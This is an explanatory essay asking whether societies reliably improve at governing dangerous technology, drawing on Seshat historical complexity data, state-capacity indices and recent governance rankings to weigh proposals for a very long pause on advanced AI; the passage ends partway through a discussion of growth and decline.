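# Do societies reliably get better at governing dangerous technology over centuries?

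## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Historians and political scientists study how societies notice that an invention can do great harm, what they do about it, and whether later generations do it better than earlier ones. These questions took on practical importance in the 2020s because some people who expect artificial intelligence to overtake humans at most kinds of thinking want governments to hold it back, and a few of them want a very long wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued for a "long reflection" before humanity commits itself to anything irreversible. A long wait would give researchers more time, and many of its supporters also expect the world to be wiser by the time someone builds the technology.

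That expectation was challenged in an online exchange among people who mostly agree that AI is dangerous. One participant thought the world was far more likely to build advanced AI too fast than never to build it, but would want to relax a ban that had lasted for decades and stifled the field, as with nuclear power. Another was not very worried about a delay of decades, and thought even 1,000 years would be worth it for a one-percentage-point higher chance of success. This participant also thought it might be better to spend 200 years improving civilisation's wisdom and decision-making than to work on unlocking AI.

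Suppose waiting a thousand years raises the chance that advanced AI leads to a flourishing civilisation from 50% to 51%, and that such a civilisation would last T years without the wait. Waiting takes up 1,000 of those years, so it increases the expected number of flourishing years if 0.51 × (T − 1,000) is larger than 0.50 × T, which is true whenever T exceeds 51,000 years. That is about a sixth of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Utilitarian philosophers have extended the same reasoning to delays of more than ten million years for a gain of one percentage point.

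But the calculation assumes the one-point improvement. If the world of the year 3000 were instead one point worse at handling AI, the long future would be an equally strong reason not to wait. The direction of the change matters far more than the length of the delay, and it depends on how societies actually develop.

The replies focused on that fact. One critic agreed that waiting 200 years would be worth it if the plan worked, but doubted that civilisation would become saner over the next century, and added that each decade of waiting brings a percentage point or more of risk from nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. Another commenter imagined that an international treaty makes AI safe, but the modern order then collapses and only successor states remain, racing to build AI. In that case it would have been better to build it before the collapse. The commenter called this scenario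 unrealistic and did not expect it, and another participant thought it improbable within decades. Someone else conceded that change is not always for the better over centuries, but held that it is over millennia, "at least the last few ones".

Some of the objections are disputes about what to value. People alive now may reasonably want the benefits in their own lifetimes, and voters would probably reject a thousand-year delay. Historical evidence can't settle those disputes, but we can use it to test the doubt about whether civilisation improves.

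### Dangerous technology, governance competence and state capacity

A dangerous technology is one whose accidents or deliberate use can kill many people or damage a whole society. The definition covers both nuclear weapons and a steam boiler in a crowded factory, which pose very different problems for a government.

"Wisdom" needs a more precise definition, because the word covers both what people value and what they manage to do. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, asks whether societies improve morally on average, at least in the attitudes they express if not in their behaviour. He sees some reason to think they do, since many cultures once celebrated wars of conquest and most people now condemn them, though states still sometimes fight them. That qualification matters here because a society can hold better opinions than its ancestors and still be no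 better at stopping what it disapproves of.

Governance competence is a society's practical ability to detect a danger, decide on a response, enforce it, correct its mistakes and coordinate with other societies. Efforts to protect the ozone layer include an example of each.

- Detect: in 1974 two chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.
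- Decide: in 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut production.
- Enforce: when monitoring stations picked up an unexplained rise in one banned gas in the 2010s, scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down.
- Correct: the original treaty demanded only that countries halve their use of the main gases, and in 1990 its members replaced the cut with a complete phase-out.
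- Coordinate: every member of the United Nations ratified the treaty, and rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply.

A society needs most of these at once. If each of the five worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work together only 59% of the time. Making one of them perfect would raise that only to 66%. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a society that is good at correcting mistakes can make up for a slow start elsewhere. But a large gain in one part of governance may still do little for the whole.

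State capacity is a narrower idea, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A government that can collect income tax from most of its workers has more of it than one that relies on customs duties at a few ports. *Good Data on Good Government*, published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, identifies it with raising taxes, maintaining order and providing public goods. The political scientists Hanson and Sigman (2021) call the corresponding abilities extractive, coercive and administrative, and they complain that scholars still understand poorly how these relate to one another. Researchers can't observe capacity directly, because a state may not use all it has, so they infer it from evidence such as tax receipts, censuses and the reach of the civil service.

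State capacity leaves better records than governance competence does, but a history of rising state capacity is good evidence about enforcement and rather weak evidence about the other four parts of competence. In the Great Leap Forward, for example, the Chinese government reorganised the working lives of hundreds of millions of farmers within a couple of years from 1958, which few states in history could have managed. Local officials inflated their harvest reports, the state kept taking grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. The state had an enormous capacity to enforce its plans, but it failed to detect the problem and correct it.

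### Three claims that sound alike

"Societies get better at this" can mean that governance competence rises on average over long periods. It can also mean that the rise is reliable, so that competence is higher at the end of any century than at the start. Or it can mean that competence grows faster than the danger it has to handle. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and the invented numbers in the table show how much they differ. "Competence needed" is the level required to control the most dangerous technology of the day.

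| Year | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance competence | 10 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 20 |
| Competence needed | 5 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 |
| Margin | +5 | +6 | −1 | −1 | −14 | −20 |

Competence doubles over five centuries, rising by an average of two points per century. Even its low points rise, from 10 to 11 to 13. A historian in year 500 would be right to call this progress. Yet competence fell in two of the five centuries, and a society that began waiting in year 100 would have been worse governed in year 200 and still slightly worse governed in year 400. Over the five centuries, competence also went from comfortably above the requirement to far below it. Even in the last century, when competence rose the most, it gained seven points while the requirement rose by thirteen.

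In *Is Progress Real?*, the historians Will and Ariel Durant wrote that we must not demand that progress be "continuous or universal", and that at almost any time some nations are probably advancing while others decline. That standard is sensible for deciding whether progress exists at all, but it is too weak for anyone planning to leave a decision to a particular future century. Uneven progress between nations also matters because the effects of a dangerous technology can cross borders. If several countries could build advanced AI, the competence of the least careful one would matter more than the world average.

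Another difficulty with the Durants' test is that it defines progress as "the increasing control of the environment by life", and by that measure a hydrogen bomb is arguably an advance. More control over nature tends to raise the second row of the table as well as the first, so an upward trend in human power does not show whether governance keeps up.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that deeper understanding of the world keeps producing technologies with more power both to improve and to damage it. His central question is how civilisation can supply enough safety to match. Timing makes this harder. *If AI Is Normal Technology, History Is Not Reassuring* grants that vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control did good immediately and continued to do so, but argues that many other kinds of transformative change do harm before they do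 good. If so, a society may eventually govern a technology well but only after governing it badly through the most dangerous decades, which may be all that matters if the technology can do irreparable harm.

Delaying AI complicates the second row. While a ban holds, the danger from finished AI systems does not grow. But enforcing the ban might well take more competence over time, if computers become cheaper and more people are nearly able to build what the law forbids. It might also take less, if safety research continues during the delay and makes the technology easier to handle. Knowing the speed of governance is not enough to tell which will happen.

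Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. A few very long data series are enough to test whether governance improves on average, although "the last few" millennia are a small sample however one reads the phrase. Testing reliability requires measuring how often governance declines, how far it falls and how long it takes to recover. The count must include societies that disappeared, because they leave fewer records and studying only the survivors would make the past look better than it was. Testing whether governance keeps pace with dangerous technology requires measuring, for particular technologies, the time between the appearance of a danger and the first controls that worked.

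### How long a wait, and better than what?

The critic who doubts that competence will improve over the next century and the commenter who expects it to improve over the next millennium may both be right. Suppose competence gains an average of one point per century, with a standard deviation of two points, and each century's change is independent of the others. The average total gain grows in proportion to time, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, because good and bad centuries partly cancel out. The chance that competence is higher after t centuries is then Φ(0.5 × √t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

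| Length of the wait | Average gain | Typical scatter | Chance of ending higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | 0.6 | 56% |
| 50 years | 0.5 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 200 years | 2 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1,000 years | 10 | 6.3 | 94% |

The inputs are made up, but the pattern holds whenever governance improves at a steady average rate with independent ups and downs. Over ten years, the historical trend is almost useless as a guide. The same institutions will be in charge, with many of the same people, and any improvement will come from specific work such as training inspectors or writing a treaty. After fifty years, nearly everyone in office will have been replaced. Over 200 years, the trend starts to become a useful guide, though in this example governance still ends up no better than it started in one case out of four.

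In the same model, any single century has a 31% chance of decline, so a run of ten centuries has about a 97% chance of containing at least one. This makes a thousand-year delay less safe than it looks, because the delay has to survive every century and needs to fail only once for AI to arrive in a bad one. The story of the treaty and the successor states is an extreme case of this problem. The model also leaves out self-reinforcing collapses, which would make the long waits look worse, and deliberate effort, which could make them look better. The proposal was to spend 200 years *trying* to improve, and one participant hoped to shorten the job by raising human intelligence through genetic engineering, which he guessed would take at least a century or two. A related reply is that a world able to keep up such a pause would already be unusually competent.

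Future governance should be compared with today's, because the alternative to waiting is to build advanced AI under present regulators, treaties and rivalries. A future government can be vain, slow and badly informed and still be worth waiting for, provided it is less so than today's. Listing the follies that a later century might commit is therefore not enough to make the case against waiting, since this century commits follies too. Bad governance today is a reason to wait only if there is some reason to expect it to improve. Today may also be a high or low point. In the invented series, a society that started waiting in year 200 was better off a century later, and one that started in year 300 was worse off, although both were on the same rising trend and neither could have known at the time whether it was at a high or low point.

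## Did states become more competent over thousands of years?

Seshat, a databank of past societies that the complexity scientist Peter Turchin and his colleagues started in 2011, provides the longest statistical test of whether governance improves on average. It covers the period from the beginnings of farming to about 1900, and by its main measure societies became enormously more complex. But the researchers mostly scored how large and elaborately organised a state was, which does not by itself show how well it was governed.

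### How Seshat scores a society

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues divided the world into ten regions and chose three places in each: one where centralised states appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between. They listed every polity that held one of these places at the turn of a century, going back as far as 9600 BCE where the evidence allowed, and found 414. Research assistants working with historians and archaeologists then collected the same 51 variables for each polity, such as whether it had full-time judges, how many people lived in its largest city, and whether it minted coins. Where specialists disagreed, the team kept both answers.

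The 51 variables combine into nine characteristics: population, territory, the size of the largest settlement, the number of levels in the hierarchy, specialised government posts, infrastructure, writing, the kinds of texts people produced, and money. The researchers used principal component analysis to find out how closely the nine were related. Each polity is treated as a point in a space with nine axes, one for each characteristic. The first principal component is the line along which the points are most spread out, and a polity's position on it is a weighted average of its nine scores. If the characteristics were unrelated, that line would account for about a ninth of the variation among polities. It accounted for 77%, and all nine characteristics contributed about equally.

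The pattern mostly held when the researchers predicted each region's polities from the other nine regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the typical score was 0.91 for North America but 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where they had only eight polities to predict.

A single number describes the complexity of very different societies reasonably well, and in most places that number rose over time. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* describes increases as more common than decreases, although societies also went through cycles of expansion and collapse. The rise was slow. In *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, Wand and Hoyer (2022) aligned the histories of 23 places at the point where each crossed from low to high complexity, then fitted one S-shaped curve to them all. The climb from the lower plateau to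 the upper one took about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 if the plateaus' boundaries are defined more loosely.

### War and the growth of states

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested 17 possible causes of this growth against one another, including irrigation, trade, class division, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and warfare. They measured complexity by a polity's size, its levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was. They compared more than 100,000 combinations of conditions to find which in one century best predicted each of these scores in the next, after allowing for the polity's existing score.

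Only agriculture and military technology had a consistent effect. The arrival of iron weapons and cavalry, which spread through much of Eurasia in the first millennium BCE, was the strongest predictor of all three measures. The best model for each measure did not include public goods such as roads, water supplies and food stores. Models that explained growth by agriculture and the useful services of the state scored between 23 and 63 points worse than the best models, on a criterion where a gap of more than 10 points leaves the worse model with essentially no support.

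The cavalry result rests on less independent evidence than the number of polities suggests. People invented mounted warfare only once, on the steppe north of the Black Sea, so anything else that spread along the same routes at the same time might explain part of the result. The finding did hold up under the team's alternative specifications, and some separate cases support it. Several chiefdoms divided the Hawaiian islands when Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Western weapons became available soon afterwards, and one ruler, Kamehameha I, used them to unify the archipelago. The Inca fit badly, because they built a huge empire without horses or iron. Turchin and his colleagues point to the llama, which could carry supplies, but the historian Walter Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, argues that llamas do little to explain an empire so large and diverse.

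If war did drive the growth of states, the institutions that spread were those that helped a polity defeat or hold off its neighbours. Many of these are also useful in peacetime. A state that can count and tax its people to fund an army can also fund a quarantine. But military competition did not reward rulers for holding back a dangerous technology. A king who refused to adopt cavalry because he thought it too destructive would probably have lost his kingdom to a rival who used it.

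The order of events is also discouraging, because the weapons came before the very large empires. A separate analysis, which Turchin and colleagues summarise in the 2022 study, found that no feature of a polity's size or government helped predict advances in its military technology. Very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry reached a region, and the European colonial empires followed effective gunpowder weapons after a similar gap. States eventually adapted to the new weapons, but by organising themselves to use them.

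War can also make the typical surviving state better organised, even if no government ever learns from a mistake, because badly organised states lose and their neighbours absorb them. This requires many states, and the failure of one must not bring down the others. It gives no protection against a technology that could destroy well-governed and badly governed states together.

### Is a more complex state a more competent one?

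Turchin makes a serious case that a society's size reflects its competence. Before farming, people cooperated in groups of hundreds or a few thousand, and they now do so in states of hundreds of millions. Getting that many strangers to pay taxes, obey the same laws and mostly live without killing each other is very hard, and a society that manages it can do many things that a village cannot.

Turchin uses his theory of cultural multilevel selection to explain why rulers, elites and commoners cooperate. In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *Cultural Multilevel Selection*, he observes that rulers would like absolute power, elites would rather oppress commoners than contribute to the ruler, and commoners would rather not pay taxes or fight. Each group gains by refusing to cooperate, but a polity in which they all refuse is easy for rivals to defeat, so strong rivals force them to make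 concessions to one another. In *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin (2025) argues that this pressure led to oppression and inequality, but also to institutions and ideologies that improve people's welfare.

Some of the data support the welcome half of that claim. In the 2022 study, somewhat higher agricultural productivity followed more specialised government. This was the study's only evidence that complexity might affect the factors that cause it. Useful institutions can also outlive the state that built them. Italy kept writing, texts and coins after the fall of Rome, and Turchin and colleagues suggest that these help later states regain their predecessors' size, so complexity ratchets upward.

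States can also improve without conquest. *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2021) includes cultural exchange and selective imitation among the mechanisms of change. This partly answers an objection in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* that comparisons with the major transitions of biological evolution fail because societies do not reproduce as organisms do. Even if the comparisons fail, a government can still copy a rival's courts or tax office.

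All this makes it likely that the average state of 1800 could carry out its decisions better than the average polity of 3000 BCE. State capacity in that sense has risen over millennia, but the case that states became better at governing overall is weaker.

Seshat records much more about whether an institution existed than about how well it worked. The 2022 measure of government adds up 11 yes-or-no items, including professional soldiers, full-time bureaucrats, a formal legal code, an examination system and courts. A polity gets the same point for corrupt courts as for honest ones. China in 1850 had a legal code, full-time officials and civil service examinations, but its government then failed to stop the Taiping Rebellion from growing into a civil war that killed around 20 million people.

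Three of the nine characteristics in the 2018 study measure how big a polity is, and a bigger polity is harder to govern. It needs more layers of officials to do what a village chief could do in person. Some of the rise in complexity therefore reflects a greater need for competence as well as greater competence.

The measures include writing and officials, which help a state detect dangers and enforce rules. But none of the 11 items records whether a government could admit an error and reverse it, or cooperate with a rival against a shared danger. Turchin and colleagues themselves warned that more complex societies "are not necessarily 'better'".

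A government's willingness to correct itself plausibly depends on who holds power and whether anyone can safely contradict them, and both vary a good deal among societies of similar size. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 cases from 31 polities, some studied at more than one date. Gary Feinman, an archaeologist, is also an author of both Seshat studies.

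The team scored each case on 27 indicators that can survive in ruins or texts, such as whether the palace was more than five times larger than an average house, whether rulers put up monuments to themselves, and whether ordinary people could gather in a large open space or walls restricted access to it. They sorted the indicators into six groups and averaged each group to a score between 0 and 1. They then added the six scores to get an autocracy index from 0 to 6, with up to four points for the concentration of power and up to two for the exclusion of citizens. Finally, they compared the index with other features of each society, one at a time.

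| Feature | Share of the variation in autocracy it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Time since farming began | 5% |
| Population | 11% |
| Levels of hierarchy | 17% |
| Material inequality | 37% |
| Officials chosen by loyalty or kinship instead of merit | 53% |
| Income from mines, trade routes, royal estates or war booty | 54% |
| Public rituals built around spectacle | 59% |

The bottom rows need some caution because the same expert usually scored both how autocratic a case was and the feature compared with it, and some of the questions overlap. One of the ritual indicators is whether the ruler was the central figure, which is close to asking whether the polity was an autocracy. The weak result for population does not have this flaw. But the sample is small, and the team chose cases its members knew well, including seven periods of Rome.

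Even so, the study is good evidence against the idea that large societies had to be autocratic, and equally against the idea that growth brings checks on power. Monte Albán, a city in southern Mexico, had relatively collective government for more than a thousand years, while Rome became more autocratic as the republic gave way to the empire. Feinman and his colleagues attribute much of the difference to where rulers got their money. Rulers who live on taxes from farmers and merchants have to bargain with them, unlike a ruler who owns a silver mine. If so, the part of competence that depends on hearing unwelcome news can get better or worse for reasons that have little to do with how advanced a society is.

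### The societies that are missing

Survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that lasted or left records, affects the Seshat databank in several ways. The researchers included only polities that existed at the turn of a century. A polity that lasted 30 years had about a 30% chance of being included, while one that lasted 300 years was certain to be. Suppose a region had ten 30-year polities and ten 300-year polities. The databank would include about three of the short-lived ones and all ten of the long-lived ones, so their average lifespan would appear to be 238 years instead of 165.

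This does not bias the long-term trend much, since a snapshot every hundred years is a fair sample of what a place was like. But it removes many of the failures and hides any decline that began and ended between two snapshots. Other declines don't show up in the data because a large neighbour took over immediately. Turchin and colleagues call these collapses "hidden" because the place still scores as complex, although the state that governed it has gone. Conquest can even make a collapse look like progress. Wand and Hoyer point out that when a more developed empire annexes a region, the region's score jumps to the conqueror's.

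Wand and Hoyer's estimate of 2,500 years also has a selection problem. They started with 35 places and dropped the 12 that never reached the threshold of high complexity, including every one in Oceania and Australia. The estimate therefore applies only to places that reached the threshold, and societies that started with low complexity were not certain to reach it.

About 3,700 of the 21,000 values in the 2018 study were missing, mostly for small societies in the distant past. Discarding every incomplete entry would have removed nearly half the polities and left a single observation for Australia and Oceania. The researchers instead estimated each missing value from the polity's other characteristics, added random error, and repeated the process 20 times. The results barely changed between repetitions. Estimating the values is much better than discarding the cases, but it assumes that these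 characteristics were related in the same way in poorly documented societies as in well-documented ones.

Few people outside the project have checked any of this. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, lists eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which use the Seshat databank. A mistake in Seshat would therefore affect most of this work. But Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, reanalysed 271 Seshat societies with a different method and found two broad types containing five smaller clusters. This suggests a jump between simple and complex societies more than a gradual change.

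Historians would be well placed to find mistakes, but Scheidel shows that most of them ignore this work. Of the 20 most recent publications citing the 2018 study, he found that three were archaeology papers, one was a dissertation on historical writing, and the rest came from economics, political science and complexity science. Scheidel is sympathetic to Turchin and mainly blames his own profession. He urges historians to engage with *The Great Holocene Transformation* but deliberately does not assess its substance, so his essay should not count as a verdict on the book.

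### Two centuries on a 2,500-year curve

Even if complexity were a good measure of competence, we could infer little about the next two centuries from the trend, because growth came in bursts. The largest states grew quickly in the third millennium BCE, stagnated in the second and grew again in the first. After cavalry had spread, the largest empires stayed at around three million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years.

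The 2022 study includes an equation that reproduces this pattern. It predicts the size of a polity one century ahead:

S′ = −0.24 + 1.2 S − 0.04 S² + 0.10 A + 0.00002 L + 0.16 M + chance

S is a polity's size on a logarithmic scale, where 6 corresponds to a population of about a million and 7 to ten million. A is the grain yield in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming became common, and M goes from 0 to 2 when iron and cavalry arrive. The squared term slows growth more as a polity gets larger, so its size settles at a level set by the other terms.

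For a polity with a yield of 1.5 tonnes and 3,000 years of farming, size settles at about 4.8 on a base-10 logarithmic scale without iron and cavalry, and at about 6.2 with them, which is roughly twenty times larger. Growth then almost stops, and time alone raises the plateau by less than 2% a century. A polity knocked below its plateau recovers about half the loss in 200 years. These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded, but the overall pattern does not depend on their exact values.

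The chance that a society will be better off after waiting therefore depends on whether it is on a plateau or in a burst of growth. In the earlier example, where governance improved at a steady average rate, the chance of being better off after 200 years was 76%. On a plateau it is close to 50%, and a society in an unusually good period is more likely to decline than to improve. During a burst the chance could be well above 76%. The equation does not predict when a burst will start, because the new technologies that trigger it come from outside the model.

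Even during the long rise that Seshat records, a 200-year delay could end at a good or a bad time for state capacity. A decision put off from 400 BCE to 200 BCE would have passed to fairly capable states, since the Han dynasty had just reunited China and Rome had just beaten Carthage. A decision put off from 20 CE to 220 would have come due in the year the Han dynasty fell, 15 years before Rome entered half a century of civil war.

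Two hundred years is also a long time for an institution to last. Wand and Hoyer found that the periods in which places crossed into high complexity without a major political break lasted only about 500 years on average, a fifth of the time the full rise in complexity took. Most of that rise therefore spanned several political orders, and a promise made under one would have lasted only if the next one kept it.

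What happens in a given century depends on wars of succession, epidemics, reforms and individual rulers. Scheidel notes that Turchin's project misses such short-term factors, as Turchin acknowledges in the book, and he would like historians to supply them. These factors matter more to a plan to wait one or two hundred years than the trend over ten thousand years does. Seshat's data series also stop in 1800 or 1900, so they cannot show whether the present is a plateau or the middle of another jump.

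## Has state capacity kept rising since 1789?

Between the French Revolution and the late twentieth century, a period that the Seshat databank mostly leaves out, governments became far better at taxing, counting and policing their populations. Since 2000, the world average for state capacity has barely moved on one major index and has risen modestly on another. Wars drove much of the earlier growth, so it is an imperfect guide to what would happen if societies waited in peace.

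### Two ways to measure two centuries

*An Index Measuring State Capacity, 1789–2018* (O'Reilly and Murphy, 2022) presents one of the broadest long-run indices. The index combines a state's fiscal capacity, its control over its territory, the rule of law, and the public goods it provides to support markets. The data come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks specialists on each country to answer the same questions about every year of its history.

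The experts answer fairly concrete questions. In an earlier index covering 1970 to 2010, *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism* (Murphy and O'Reilly, 2020) measured fiscal capacity by a government's main source of money. A state that cannot raise revenue scores 0, and one that relies on loans and foreign aid scores 1. Income from state-controlled assets such as oil scores 2, taxes on land and trade score 3, and taxes on sales, incomes and profits score 4. For territory, the experts estimate the percentage of the country where the state can impose its will on people who reject its authority. A statistical model then combines their answers.

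Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Lay of the Land*, a working paper, that experts asked about a government's abilities probably look at its results, so a country that is rich and peaceful for other reasons will seem to have a capable state. They instead recorded whether a state had a modern census, a permanent statistical office and a regular statistical yearbook, which is easier to verify. They focused on information because a government needs it for almost everything else it does, including taxation, conscription and public health. The published index adds civil registers and population registers (Dincecco and Wang, 2022, *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*).

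Counting how many of these institutions a state has would treat them as equally informative, although a yearbook is harder to produce than a census. Brambor and colleagues therefore used item response theory, which examiners use to score tests whose questions differ in difficulty. The chance that a state has a given institution is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the state's information capacity, β is the difficulty of the institution, and λ is how sharply the institution separates strong states from weak ones. If λ is 1, a state whose θ is one unit above the β of a census has a 73% chance of having a census, and a state whose θ is one unit below has a 27% chance. The model estimates the most likely value of θ from the institutions each state had.

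The sample covers 85 states and is biased towards states that survived. To qualify, a state generally had to match a country that exists today, so the researchers left out the Transvaal, the Orange Free State and Zanzibar. They included five German principalities that later became part of unified Germany, but only because they had extra funding for them.

### The rise and its interruptions

Sweden held the first modern census of a populous country in 1749 and set up a statistical office in 1756. It kept the early results secret because they showed how few people the country had to defend it. In 1789 hardly any other state had either a census or a statistical office. All 85 states studied have since published a statistical yearbook. Very few states introduced a census, statistical office or yearbook after 1970, because most already had them.

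Some governments lost these abilities. France opened a statistical office in 1800, closed it in 1812 as Napoleon invaded Russia, and did not reopen it until 1833. Prussia founded one in 1805, closed it in 1806 after Napoleon's victory at Jena, and restored it in 1810 to help rebuild the state. Denmark and Norway's joint office opened in 1797, failed to complete the 1801 census, and closed in 1819. Denmark had no replacement until 1834. Around the Second World War, information capacity fell in many of the 85 states as governments postponed censuses and stopped publishing yearbooks.

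Our World in Data's *State Capacity* uses Hanson and Sigman's index, which combines 21 indicators and covers 1960 to 2015. A large majority of countries improved. Gains were most common in countries that started with little capacity, such as Uganda and Vietnam, but Germany also improved from a high level. The countries that lost capacity were often in armed conflict.

These measures have ceilings. Once a state has a census, a statistical office and a yearbook, the three-part information index cannot register further improvement. A government that relies on income tax cannot score higher than 4 on revenue, however well it collects the tax. The measures also miss new kinds of weakness, since a state could have a perfect score for information capacity without knowing who owns the large computing centres on its territory.

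### Wars, taxes and parliaments

In *State Capacity and Long-Run Economic Performance*, Dincecco and Katz study 11 countries from 1650 to 1913 and attribute the growth of European states to two reforms. The first was fiscal centralisation, which ended bargaining over taxes between kings and provinces by creating a uniform national tax system. Before then, a king usually had to negotiate with each province separately. Each tried to pay little and let the others fund the kingdom, so revenue stayed low even where the king claimed absolute power.

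The second reform, limited government, gave parliament annual control of the budget. Rulers had gained glory from wars that their subjects paid for, and the elites who had to approve new taxes often refused because they expected the king to waste the money. They were more willing to pay once they could supervise the spending. After both reforms, France could raise about nine times as much revenue per person as before.

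The economies of fiscally centralised states also grew 0.17 to 0.43 percentage points a year faster, when average growth was 0.62% a year. Over a century, that difference makes a country roughly a fifth to a half richer than it would otherwise have been. Dincecco and Katz found no significant direct effect of limited government on growth.

The study counts limited government as established only if parliament kept its power over the budget for at least two decades. This rule sensibly excludes constitutions that existed only on paper, but it also excludes parliaments that gained control of the budget and soon lost it. France qualifies only from about 1870, more than 80 years after its revolution. Because the rule omits failed attempts, the resulting dates look like a series of permanent steps forward.

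Many of the dates follow military defeat. France conquered the Low Countries in 1795, and the Dutch adopted a national tax system under French rule in 1806. France annexed Piedmont in 1802, and Prussia reformed its taxes after losing to Napoleon in 1806. Murphy and O'Reilly summarise a large literature in which the threat of war leads states to invest in taxation, and the investment then helps them do other things. O'Reilly and Murphy also found that past warfare predicts state capacity in their longer index.

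But war does not always have this effect. Napoleon also invaded Spain and Portugal, which did not centralise their taxes until the 1840s and 1850s. Dincecco and Wang note that rulers who could borrow abroad or live on raw material exports often had little reason to build a tax system. They also point out that the Afghan state could do little outside Kabul even with two decades of American military support. Sweden and Denmark centralised their taxes in peacetime, in 1861 and 1903.

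A state that can fund a war does not necessarily govern well. In *State Capacity and Economic Growth*, Ogilvie (2023) criticises the use of revenue as the main measure of capacity and argues that historians should examine how states spent the money. States spent much of it on war, and some on industrial policy and promoting a national culture.

The best-documented reason for states to build capacity is the need to prepare for war, and a peaceful century of waiting would weaken that need. A ban on advanced AI would probably last only if the major powers trusted one another somewhat, and governments that trust one another have less need to prepare for war. Renewed rivalry might make them build capacity again, but it would also tempt them to break the ban.

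State capacity has also grown for peaceful reasons. From 1853, international congresses of statisticians spread common methods for taking a census, so later governments could import the expertise. The new republics of Latin America took censuses partly to govern their territory and partly to look like modern nations to foreign powers. The gains between 1960 and 2015 came without a war between great powers, although the Cold War kept many governments under threat for more than half of that time. Capacity can therefore grow in peacetime, but anyone planning a long wait should not count on it growing as fast as it did in the nineteenth century.

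### The record since 2000

The Berggruen Governance Index, a project of the Berggruen Institute, the Hertie School in Berlin and the University of California, Los Angeles, scores 145 countries from 2000 to 2023. It defines state capacity as the ability to tax, borrow and spend, control territory, run a competent and honest bureaucracy, and maintain predictable law. The Sun Malaysia's *Global Governance Report Highlights Future Shock Risks as Democratic Accountability Slips* (2026) gives the average scores, out of 100.

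| | 2000 | 2023 | Countries that rose | Countries that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58 | 69 | 135 | 4 |
| State capacity | 48 | 49 | 56 | 57 |
| Democratic accountability | 65 | 64 | 48 | 54 |

Public goods here include health, education, infrastructure and a clean environment. They can improve even when state capacity doesn't increase, because people get richer and because vaccines and mobile phones get cheaper. Rising living standards therefore don't by themselves show that governments have become more competent.

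Few countries changed much relative to the others. The Berggruen Institute's *2026 Berggruen Governance Index* (2026) sorted 145 countries into four groups, and only 21 changed group. Jamaica was the only country to join the strongest group, while Argentina, Botswana, Hungary, Poland and Hong Kong left it.

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are a second source. They combine surveys and expert assessments from 35 sources, but until recently they could not show a global trend at all. The old method set the world average to zero every year. If every government had become equally worse, no country's score would have changed. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, removed this restriction and recalculated the scores back to 1996. Their revised model is

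y = α + β(g + ε)

where y is the rating that one source gives a country in one year, g is the quality of governance the researchers want to estimate, and ε is error. The terms α and β convert each source's scale to a common one. In the old model they could change every year, which absorbed any worldwide movement. They are now fixed for each source, so the average of g can rise or fall.

On the new scale, government effectiveness rose until about 2016 and seems to have slipped a little after 2020. The rise is statistically significant, and 65% of economies had a higher score in 2024 than in 2004. The rule of law and the control of corruption show no clear global trend. The fixed conversion assumes that each source applied the same standard for nearly three decades. If respondents came to expect more of their governments, the scores would understate the improvement.

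Different definitions help explain why the World Bank finds a gain and Berggruen finds almost no change. The World Bank counts the quality of public services as part of effectiveness, while Berggruen scores many of those services under public goods, which rose. Berggruen also includes the rule of law in state capacity, and the World Bank finds no clear improvement in the rule of law.

The most optimistic recent figures come from the Chandler Good Government Index, which covers 133 countries. Tullahoma News' *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (2026) reports that more of them improved than in any earlier edition. This does not contradict the Berggruen figures, which stop in 2023. But five years of data that begin during a pandemic are not enough to tell a recovery from a lasting improvement. Even in this edition, several strong performers in Europe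 and North America were gradually declining.

The United States is one of the few countries able to build advanced AI. Its state capacity was already below its historical level before Donald Trump returned to office, according to Democracy News Alliance's *Governance study* (2026). *State Capacity and American Power* (Lewis, 2026) likewise describes a long decline that preceded the administration's cuts to the civil service.

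### Growing faster or shrinking less

Economic historians have found a pattern that may help explain these uneven results. In *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance* (2017), Stephen Broadberry and John Wallis studied annual incomes, in some European countries from the thirteenth century onwards. They divided average growth into two parts:

average growth = (share of years growing × growth rate in those years) − (share of years shrinking × rate of decline in those years)

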